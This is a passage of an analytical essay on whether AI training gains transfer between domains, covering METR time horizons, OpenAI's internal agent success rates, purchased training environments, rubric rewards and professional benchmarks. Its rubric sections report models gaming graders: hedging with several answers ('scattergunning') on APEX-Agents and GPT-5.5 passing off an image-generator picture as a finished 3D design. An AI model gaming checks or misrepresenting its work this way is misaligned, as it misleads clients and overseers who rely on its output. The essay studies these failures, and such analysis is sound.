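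So for this model, most of the gain in a checkable subject needed neither a verifier nor problems from that subject. One explanation is that short reinforcement learning mainly brings out skills from pretraining, which many kinds of practice can do. That fits how quickly the model improved, reaching 76.4% with 1,000 chat prompts. Qwen models are also unusually easy to improve, as the experiment with random rewards showed. But Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger Qwen model and report that it held in a Llama model too.

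Correctness probably also influenced the reward. People tend to prefer right answers to wrong ones, so a reward model trained on their preferences may have learned to recognise good reasoning. It would then act as a rough verifier, less exact than an answer key but usable on any prompt.

Training with an exact check still helped most on the hardest problems. On three years of AIME questions, the base model scored 7.7%, the chat-trained model 11.7% and the model trained on mathematics with a verifier 14.3%. Chat training produced about 60% of the gain from training with a verifier on AIME, compared with more than 90% on MATH-500.

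These runs were also very short, at 60 rounds of training each, and answers were limited to 3,072 tokens. DeepSeek kept its preference-based training short to avoid reward hacking, so a reward model may substitute well for a verifier in a three-hour run but poorly in one that lasts three months. The experiment also left out long reasoning and tool use, which account for much of what frontier models now do.

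Yin and colleagues found that the order of training matters too. When they trained on mathematics and then on chat, the model scored 83.2% on MATH-500 and 48.8% on AlpacaEval. When they trained on chat first, the later mathematics training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%. Mixing the two kinds of prompt under one reward model gave 78.6% on MATH-500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. At this scale, weak conversational ability is therefore largely the result of a developer's choice to train only on mathematics, since training on chat as well would improve it a lot with almost no loss in mathematics.

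### Why some mathematical training doesn't transfer

Results for finished models are less consistent. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, all strong on recent mathematics benchmarks. It tests them on other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, coding and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. A "transferability index" measures how far each model's gains in mathematics carried over. Only some of the models improved in other areas.

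The training method is a likely reason for the difference. In one of Yin and colleagues' runs, the model imitated 5,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, and its score on GPQA, the expert-level science test, fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would give about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left the GPQA score unchanged at 43.4%. In reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it wrote itself, which probably disturbs its other behavior less than copying answers from another source.

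Even then, transfer isn't guaranteed. Training with a verifier on questions from many subjects lowered the GPQA score to 38.9%, although most of the training questions were scientific. The drop is only about nine questions and could be chance, but we would expect a gain if practice on science questions always helped with other science questions.

### Judgement tasks at METR

Anthropic has observed that every ability it measures has followed the same curve, which suggests that gains carry over much more broadly in frontier models. In METR's November 2026 update, which allows an outside comparison, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

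METR also included work that needs judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

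Newer models are better at designing evaluations, though. METR rated designs by models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while designs by models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently, a design can meet METR's bar and still not be useful to its staff.

These results show that models also improve where no verifier exists. They don't show whether judgement is improving as fast as software skill, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into doublings. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on judgement tasks to remain hard to establish.

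The poor designs may have causes besides the lack of a verifier. A useful evaluation has to fill a gap in what METR already has, which its researchers know far better than any model does. Those researchers design evaluations professionally, so they are demanding judges and would probably reject many proposals from people too. Scoring a philosophical argument needs less inside knowledge, so it is a fairer test of judgement, but the result depends on whose scores are treated as correct.

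A program scores almost all of METR's older tasks, so they can reveal little about whether checkability affects performance. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes a search for features of these tasks that go with unusually strong performance. The analyst named the features in advance to avoid selecting chance results. Almost none made a clear difference. The exception was whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, and even that was barely significant on one measure. The analyst still believes that models are unusually strong at some kinds of tasks, but suspects that this is easier to see outside METR's tasks.

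Some evidence suggests that gains can fail to reach even closely related work. WeirdML V2, which tests machine-learning programming without external tools, was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on this kind of set-up. If so, training agents to program with tools did little to improve programming without them. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

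### Success rates inside OpenAI

Real work at an AI company is a harder test of transfer than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that these were delegated tasks, so 46% is not the share of all research that agents could do. Researchers presumably delegate work they expect an agent to manage and keep much of the rest.

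Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those on inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as good at watching tests but shaky at writing core code.

One would hardly expect this from the simple view that checkable tasks improve fastest. A developer can check a change to inference code by comparing the new program's output with the old program's and timing both. Faster inference code is also extremely valuable to OpenAI because it saves money on every request. Monitoring a training run seems to depend much more on judgement.

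Wei's conditions offer a partial answer. Some faults in serving code may appear only under heavy traffic on many machines, so a thorough check could be slow and expensive. A developer could then give a model far fewer attempts at such work than at short programming problems. On this reading, code varies in how easily it can be checked, and some of it is barely more checkable than management advice. Companies also keep much of this software private, so models have probably seen less of it in pretraining than of ordinary web code.

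Monitoring may be easier than it sounds. If three-quarters of all checks find nothing wrong, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 75% of the time without understanding anything, and 79% would be only slightly better. The 25% for inference code is harder to reach by giving a default answer, because a program that doesn't work is useless. The two kinds of task may also differ in how hard they are for people.

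The low figure is more striking given Anthropic's speed test, in which Claude Mythos Preview far outdid skilled researchers at making training code faster. Inference work often also aims to make a model run faster. Models can evidently excel at such work when the program is small and a computer scores every attempt, yet still fail most of the time in a company's real systems. Whether a task is tidy or messy seems to matter here at least as much as whether it can be checked.

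eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes a September report from OpenAI, which found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Most of the agents' work was coding, running evaluations, troubleshooting and monitoring, and only a small part was high-level planning.

The September success rates also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, as The Rundown AI points out. For example, if agents succeed at 46 tasks, fail at 54 and another 25 have uncertain outcomes, the success rate is 46% when the uncertain tasks are excluded and 37% when they are included in the total. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common where results are hard to check, so excluding them would inflate success rates most on the work to which the agents' skills may not transfer.

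### Real work and benchmark horizons

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check. Naam, a technology writer, argues that the gap is enormous and undermines influential forecasts of AI progress. Benchmark builders need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, so they favour clear-cut tasks over the messy ones found in real jobs, even within computer science.

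Naam compares horizons at 80% success. The more cautious ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, compare each company's results with what METR's data would predict for models of the same general capability. For the strongest models available on September 1, Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Agents in these companies therefore fail more than one time in five on tasks that would take a person longer than those times.

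However, the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's direct measurements are lower. METR's 27 hours is the horizon at 50% success. With the slope (β) of 0.6 that METR found on its tasks, the horizon at 80% success is about a fifth as long, or 5.4 hours. That is about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the ratio of 133 comes mostly from the extrapolation, and a ratio of around 30 is a fairer starting point.

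Some of this gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection that Naam lists among the criticisms of the post. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, perhaps because someone has deleted the necessary data, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85) to succeed at 80% overall. At METR's slope, it can do that only on tasks about a fifth as long as those on which it completes 80% of the possible ones. If 20% were impossible, it would have to complete every possible task. Few of METR's tasks are impossible, since people have completed most of them.

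Comparing the two at 50% success reduces this problem, because the same 15% of impossible tasks would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.5. Assuming METR's slope, OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours. METR's 27 hours is about 11 times as long, which is still a big difference but much smaller than 33 or 133 times.

The best reply to Naam is that the two horizons seem to be measured in different people's hours. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, while OpenAI seems to use the hours of its own researchers, who know the company's systems. This can make a large difference, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. If outsiders would also take five times as long at OpenAI, its 2.4-hour horizon would be about 12 hours on METR's scale, and METR's horizon would be only about twice as long. If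 they would take 18 times as long, OpenAI's horizon would be the longer one.

METR's horizons are themselves uncertain. ErnestScribbler calculates that if the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian advise reading horizons alongside plots of how well human time predicts difficulty, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. Their advice applies particularly to the new 27-hour figure.

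These corrections weaken Naam's point about length more than the one about reliability. At OpenAI, the tasks that agents complete half the time are about 12 times as long as those they complete 80% of the time, compared with about five times as long on METR's curve. Agents thus fail at short real tasks more often than their success at long ones would suggest. Impossible tasks, vague instructions or missing permissions could explain part of this. Benchmark designers remove the last two, and practice on clean, checkable problems does little to prepare a model for them.

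Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, an increase of 1.05 in log-odds. At METR's slope, the horizon doubled about 1.75 times in seven or eight months, or once every four to four and a half months. This is only slightly slower than METR's 3.6 months. Both trends could be real if agents are improving quickly at longer tasks while still failing at a minority of short ones. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

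Nobody has published comparable figures for Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead in this kind of work. In November METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as finding that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration.

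If METR is right, models are already very useful in real research, even if they are reliable only on short tasks. A researcher can divide a project into small pieces, give them to several agents and discard the failures. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. The estimated rate of progress also relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which consists mostly of checkable tasks.

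## Buying expert data and training environments for professional work

When training on mathematics and code doesn't improve a model's work in banking or law, a developer can pay for training in those fields. Few professional tasks come with an automatic check, but Wei argued that people can often create one by doing some work in advance, and AI companies now pay experts to do this on a large scale. If this training makes models strong in areas where they were weak, then they were weak largely because developers had neglected those areas.

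### What developers buy

The simplest thing developers buy is a worked example, in which an expert completes a task and the model learns to imitate the result. For longer jobs, developers want a record of every step, including each search, click and calculation. Imitation needs only one good record per task, while reinforcement learning needs a grader and several attempts of different quality.

Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment start-ups for Epoch AI. Many of the environments they describe are copies of real software, such as the Bloomberg terminal, a data service for financial professionals. One task might be to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies. A grader would then compare the model's figures with the correct ones. One copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks.

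Tasks also have to be suitably difficult, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. One person suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

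### From a lawyer's brief to a reward

Graders can easily check a growth rate against an answer key, but they need a rubric to judge a legal opinion. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, uses rubrics in its benchmark APEX-Agents, whose tasks have the same parts as training tasks. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, professionals spend 5 to 10 days creating a "world", which contains the files of an imagined project. They then write tasks that use those files. Each task has a rubric, which a language model applies to the finished work.

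*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one of the legal tasks, in which the model has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as defined in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The files describe the breach and the GDPR, but also include material about another client and privacy laws elsewhere.

The rubric below is an invented example for such a task. Its weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which classes criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfalls to avoid.

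| Criterion | Type | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the breach exposed personal data | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Cites the GDPR's definition of personal data | Important | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Lists every type of data that the breach exposed | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Begins with the conclusion | Optional | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Doesn't rely on privacy laws outside the EU | Pitfall | 0.9 | yes | yes |

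The reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight:

reward = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The total weight is 3.6. Answer A earns (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3.6, or 0.72.

Suppose the model also writes answer C, which gets the conclusion right and avoids the pitfall but does nothing else the rubric rewards (0.53), and answer D, which earns credit only for beginning with its conclusion (0.08). If the grader accepted only perfect answers, all four would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them. With the rubric's partial credit, GRPO gives A an advantage of +0.80, C +0.05 and D −1.65, so training can begin before the model can do the whole task.

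But answer B also earns 0.72, despite its wrong conclusion. Training would reinforce it as much as answer A. Raising the conclusion's weight to 3 would give A 0.82 and B 0.46, so the lawyer has to decide how much each criterion matters as well as what to check.

### Sellers and prices

Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly data labelled by people. They now also sell training environments, and many start-ups specialise in them. AI companies build their own environments too. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models.

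Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. At the bankers' rate, that would pay for 1.3 to 13 hours of an expert's time, before the seller's other costs and profit. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like the messaging service Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive sale. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

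In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At these prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Mercor alone advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. The computing therefore usually costs more than the task, so a cheap task with a faulty grader can waste far more than its price.

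One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This founder expected demand for office tasks such as updating customer records, which are both, to grow rapidly. Another interviewee thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking, and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well. The interviewees sell environments or work with them, so their forecasts may be optimistic, but they know what customers are ordering. Their comments support a combination of the first two views, in which developers look for work that is both checkable and worth money.

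Spending more money doesn't guarantee better tasks. Interviewees said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. One worried that contractors might use a language model to write the tasks, in which case the developer would be paying for expertise it already had.

### How much a rubric adds

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether rubrics make better rewards than a judge's overall impression. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, sampling 16 answers to each. Stronger models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually from a reference answer.

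One experiment used 3,500 prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, all from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge sees a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
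| Judge sees a physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge sees a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with the judge's unaided rating, a reference answer added 7.8 points, a model's rubric added 8.1 and the combination added 12.0. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a good answer. The answer may therefore be the expensive part of an expert's contribution, since a model can turn it into a checklist. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, worked less well in the main experiments, so a developer can't use one rubric for everything.

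In the main experiments, a small model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers both in training and in the HealthBench tests, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o mini rates highly. But training with rubrics also improved accuracy on GPQA, which has an answer key, by up to 7% relative to training with ratings the judge gave without rubrics, so the trained model did learn something more general.

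Rubrics can also help where a verifier exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining rubric and verifier rewards did better than either alone. It also covers rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using experts' rubrics to give finance agents more frequent feedback.

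### How models exploit rubrics

In July 2026 Mercor discovered that models were raising their scores on APEX-Agents by giving several answers to questions that had only one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scattergunning". The rubrics checked only whether the correct information was present, so a model that was unsure whether to use a mean or a median could report both and always get credit, while picking one at random would get credit half the time. If a banker reported both, the client would have to guess which figure was right.

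Nobody has shown that rubric training taught the models to hedge. Hedging is sensible when instructions are vague, and Mercor acknowledges that some of its tasks needed to be more specific. But training with such a rubric would reward hedging whenever it worked, a flaw that a model could learn to exploit.

Fixing the problem took a lot of expert labour. Specialists audited the tasks three times, and Mercor's researchers labelled 1,407 rubric decisions by hand to develop a judge that gives no credit to answers that hedge by listing many possibilities. The new judge catches far more of these answers, but its false negative rate is 8.0%, compared with the old one's 5.3%. Under the new judge, most of the newest models' scores didn't fall, but some older models' scores fell by more than 20%, even though their instructions warned them not to hedge.

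Some deception is visible only to a judge that can use professional software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a commission for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but anyone who opened the 3D file would see that the model supposedly shown in the picture was crude and misshapen.

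The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that was supposed to open and inspect such files, and set its threshold so that its average matched human verdicts on four earlier systems. On newer models the judge was far too lenient, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost correctly, which is useful for a leaderboard. That isn't enough for training, because GRPO compares answers to the same task, and a judge that scores a fake picture above an honest but plain one would train the model to produce fakes.

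Having human experts grade every attempt would be very expensive. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has about 20,000 prompts, so one pass through it with 16 answers per prompt produces about 320,000 answers. If an expert spent an hour on each at $150 an hour, grading them would cost about $48 million, for a model with only 7 billion parameters. This cost is the main reason to have an expert write a rubric once and let a model apply it.

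Experts don't always agree on which piece of work is better. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), specialists compared pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced them. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that one piece is always better and that each expert independently recognises it with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, so q is about 0.82. On the same assumptions, the automated grader would be right about 75% of the time.

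That would put J, the measure of how strongly rewards push in the right direction, at about 0.5 for the automated grader and 0.65 for an expert. Both values are high enough for training to work. Hedging and faked pictures are a bigger danger, because the grader consistently misjudges them.

### GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index

Three benchmarks measure how much professional work models can do, and their results differ widely. The table draws on Brand and Burnham's February 2026 comparison.

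| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, in banking, consulting and law | 240 freelance projects |
| Origin | Written by experts | Written by experts and made harder for models | Real jobs from the freelance site Upwork |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Office documents | Text answers | 3D models, animation, design, audio |
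| Grading | Experts compare it with a professional's work | A model applies a rubric | People compare it with a professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Scores have risen on all three benchmarks. In the original GDPval study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports a best score of 24.0% at the benchmark's launch in January 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives Gemini 4 Carbon 84.2% in November. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety reports a rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, with Claude Fable 5 achieving the higher score.

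The rise in APEX-Agents scores overstates progress. Mercor made the tasks clearer in September, which raised scores overall. The original tasks were public, so developers could have trained on them or on close imitations. Mercor also reports both the share of tasks a model completes perfectly and the higher average share of criteria it meets, so figures from different dates may not be strictly comparable.

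GDPval is probably also easier for models trained on similar work. Mercor scored models on 213 public GDPval tasks and on 132 new ones that its own experts wrote. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 88.3% on the public tasks to 75.8% on the new ones, and the five leading models lost between 9.5 and 17.9 points. But the new tasks may be harder, and Mercor earns money when developers decide they need new tasks.

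Newer models' GDPval results often compare them only with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with an Elo rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. These differences are within the margin of error, so models from three companies have evidently become about equally good at this kind of task, but the ratings don't measure how close they are to professionals.

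Task length doesn't explain why the three benchmarks give such different results. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet in February models did much worse on it than on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, the success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer and may rise slightly.

An important difference between GDPval and APEX-Agents is how much the model has to find out for itself. GDPval supplies the necessary files and full instructions. In APEX-Agents, the model must find the relevant material among unrelated files, and in the new version it may also have to search old messages to learn how the client wants something calculated. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of attempts, although their instructions mentioned them. When Kimi K3 did search, its success on those tasks rose by 29.7%. Developers can probably teach a model to look for missing information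 much more easily than they can teach it finance.

Strict grading also lowers scores. In September, GPT-6 Astra led APEX-Agents' corporate law tasks with 67.9%. In November, the best score on Harvey LAB, which has 1,749 legal tasks that require finished memos and marked-up contracts, was 27.4%. Harvey LAB counts only work that meets every criterion. If a memo has to meet 20 criteria and the model meets each one 95% of the time, only 36% of its memos will pass. A client may reasonably insist on meeting every criterion, but a model with such a score is much better at law than you would guess from the score.

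Scores on the Remote Labor Index are low mainly because its projects require precise visual work in 3D design, video and animation programs, and language models are still worse at operating graphical software than at writing. Developers may also have trained less for this work. Barber and Denain name coding and office work as the main directions for new environments, and they don't mention animation or 3D design. The low scores therefore fit the difficulty view and the selection view about equally well.

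### The same model before and after training

The most useful evidence of what a purchase achieves comes from training a single model for a profession and testing it before and after.

The company Noeri published such results on November 23, 2026. It starts with an open model and adapts it to a customer's problem by improving the training data, the model and the *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. According to Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.7% on PRBench, a finance and law benchmark from Scale AI, while Noeri's version of it scored 66.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4%. On Harvey LAB, Noeri's version scored 40.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 18.5%.

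Part of the gain came from spending more on each task. Noeri's version cost 13.1 cents a task for its best PRBench result, compared with 1.8 cents for the original model. A setting that cost 2.1 cents scored 57.4%, so about half of the 17-point gain came at nearly the original cost, and the rest came with a sixfold increase from there. Even the first half can't all be due to training, because the harness changed too.

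Noeri's lead also varied by subject. It was large in law and office operations, but on tests of drug discovery, biology research and medical records, Noeri only roughly equalled the best general model. One would expect this pattern if large developers had already trained heavily for science but less for law. Noeri's models may also have learned what rubric graders reward, which would help most on open-ended legal work. Noeri says the gains hold on tasks its models had never seen, but gains on new tasks graded in the same way wouldn't rule this out.

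In June, Mercor (2026) reported a similar case, in which training with an algorithm from Trajectory Labs raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 5% to 25% on the APEX-Agents benchmark. The new score was slightly higher than the best model's score when the benchmark launched. But Mercor wrote the test and sells training data, and if the practice tasks closely resembled the test tasks, part of the gain would come from familiarity.

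Both companies profit from the conclusion that targeted training works, and outsiders have not replicated either result. Gunjal and colleagues also work for a data seller, but they published their training sets, so others can check the findings. The closest independent evidence is for ordinary conversation, where Yin and colleagues' model kept improving as they added chat prompts.

A good experiment in finance would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of purchased finance tasks, such as none, 1,000 and 10,000, and run them with the same harness and at the same cost. Bankers would then grade the work without knowing which copy had produced it. Testing the copies on legal work as well would show whether any improvement extended beyond finance.

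### Whether developers must buy each skill separately

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that the market for training environments shows how poorly models generalise. People don't need to rehearse every program they will use before starting a job. If models could soon learn at work as people do, developers would have little reason to spend so much on teaching them to use spreadsheets and web browsers in advance. Patel thinks that if models can't learn this way, AI that can do most human jobs is not close.

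Patel gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a standard problem and a model could easily learn it. Patel argued that a job contains many such small tasks, which differ between laboratories and even from day to day, and that nobody can build a training set for each. A human assistant learns them from a little feedback.

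One reply is that buying skills in advance can make sense even for a model that learns well, because the developer has to teach it Excel only once and every copy then has the skill. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one employer, which no developer can sell to everybody.

Mechanize gave a more ambitious reply in 2025, before Patel's essay. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained language models separately for each task. Pretraining on enough varied text then produced a model that could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Mechanize expected practice in thousands of varied environments to have a similar effect, so that a model would learn how to approach unfamiliar work. (Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this being true.)

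Developers would buy many environments whether each taught one narrow skill or variety produced general ability, so the size of the market doesn't show which is true. The number of tasks a model needs to learn a new kind of work is more informative. If broad practice generalises, a model already trained in a hundred kinds of workplace should need far fewer tasks to become competent in another than a model trained in ten. Nobody has published such a comparison.

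The Remote Labor Index provides some indirect evidence for Mechanize's side. Its best score rose more than sixfold in under eight months, even though its mix of animation, architecture and jewellery design is very different from the coding and office work that the environment market focuses on. However, the Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better tools, bigger budgets and a second agent to criticise their work, and developers may have bought visual training without disclosing it.

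## Prose style and creative writing under reasoning-focused training

Writing helps test how far developers' choices explain models' uneven abilities. It was the most common work-related use of ChatGPT in 2025, and pretraining data contains a huge amount of good prose, but there is no automatic check for whether a story is good. If models improve mainly where developers aim training, models built for reasoning should write little better than their predecessors, or even worse, whereas if general ability drives progress, their writing should improve along with their mathematics and code.

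### Altman on GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, shortly after Sam Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. The company denied that the model was a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

At a developer town hall on January 26, 2026, someone asked Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he answered, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had decided, for good reason, to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5, but gave no date.

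Such a trade-off is what one would expect if developers' choices determine what models are good at, though developers rarely describe one so openly. But Altman didn't say that reasoning training itself damaged the prose. GPT-4.5 also had an advantage from pretraining, since it predicted text better than GPT-4o, o1 or o3 in Kaplan's comparison.

OpenAI's models had not been getting steadily worse at writing either. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called it clearly better than the company's earlier models at both creative writing and coding.

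### Reasoning switched on and off

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with counterparts that answer directly. It uses WritingBench, on which a language model scores the writing, and the 2025 AIME.

| Model | WritingBench, direct | WritingBench, reasoning | AIME, direct | AIME, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.8 | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 | 79.1 | 24.6% | 73.9% |
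| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1-0528 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 43.9% | 87.5% |

The Qwen3-8B results give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same model with different instructions. Reasoning more than tripled the model's mathematics score but raised its writing score by less than a point.

Liu and colleagues then had Claude 4.5 Sonnet classify the steps in the models' reasoning. On mathematics problems, the models often checked their answers and went back to try another approach. On writing tasks, they mostly planned and rarely criticized a draft. This is probably because RLVR had rewarded checking in mathematics, where it leads to right answers, but no similar training had rewarded revising a paragraph.

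Reasoning doesn't reliably help models analyse stories either. *LitVISTA* (2026) tests how well models follow the structure of literary narratives. Reasoning greatly improved one aspect of GPT-5.1's performance on the test, but DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did worse or less consistently with reasoning.

Human judgments of reasoning models' writing are more mixed. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model wrote each story. They preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's 60% of the time when GPT-5 used its automatic reasoning setting and 63% when it used its high setting. But they preferred DeepSeek-R1's stories to DeepSeek-V3's only 43% of the time.

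The DeepSeek comparison is better evidence of the effect of reasoning training, because R1 and V3 share their pretraining, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways. The 43% is 60 of 140 votes, and its margin of error just includes 50%. R1's reasoning training may therefore have made its stories slightly worse or left them about as good, but there is no sign that it improved them.

A group of language models judged the same 60 pairs and chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of them, including 19 of the 20 DeepSeek pairs. The researchers had selected these judges because their scores agreed fairly well with human ratings of older stories (a correlation of 0.65). The judges gave the new stories higher engagement scores when their sentences were shorter (a correlation of −0.70 between score and sentence length), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. If a developer used these judges'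 scores as a reward, a model could learn to raise its scores by writing shorter sentences, without readers liking its stories any better.

### How much variety each training stage removes

A model's stories can each be good but very similar to one another. Researchers usually measure this similarity by converting each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning or style, and calculating how close the embeddings are.

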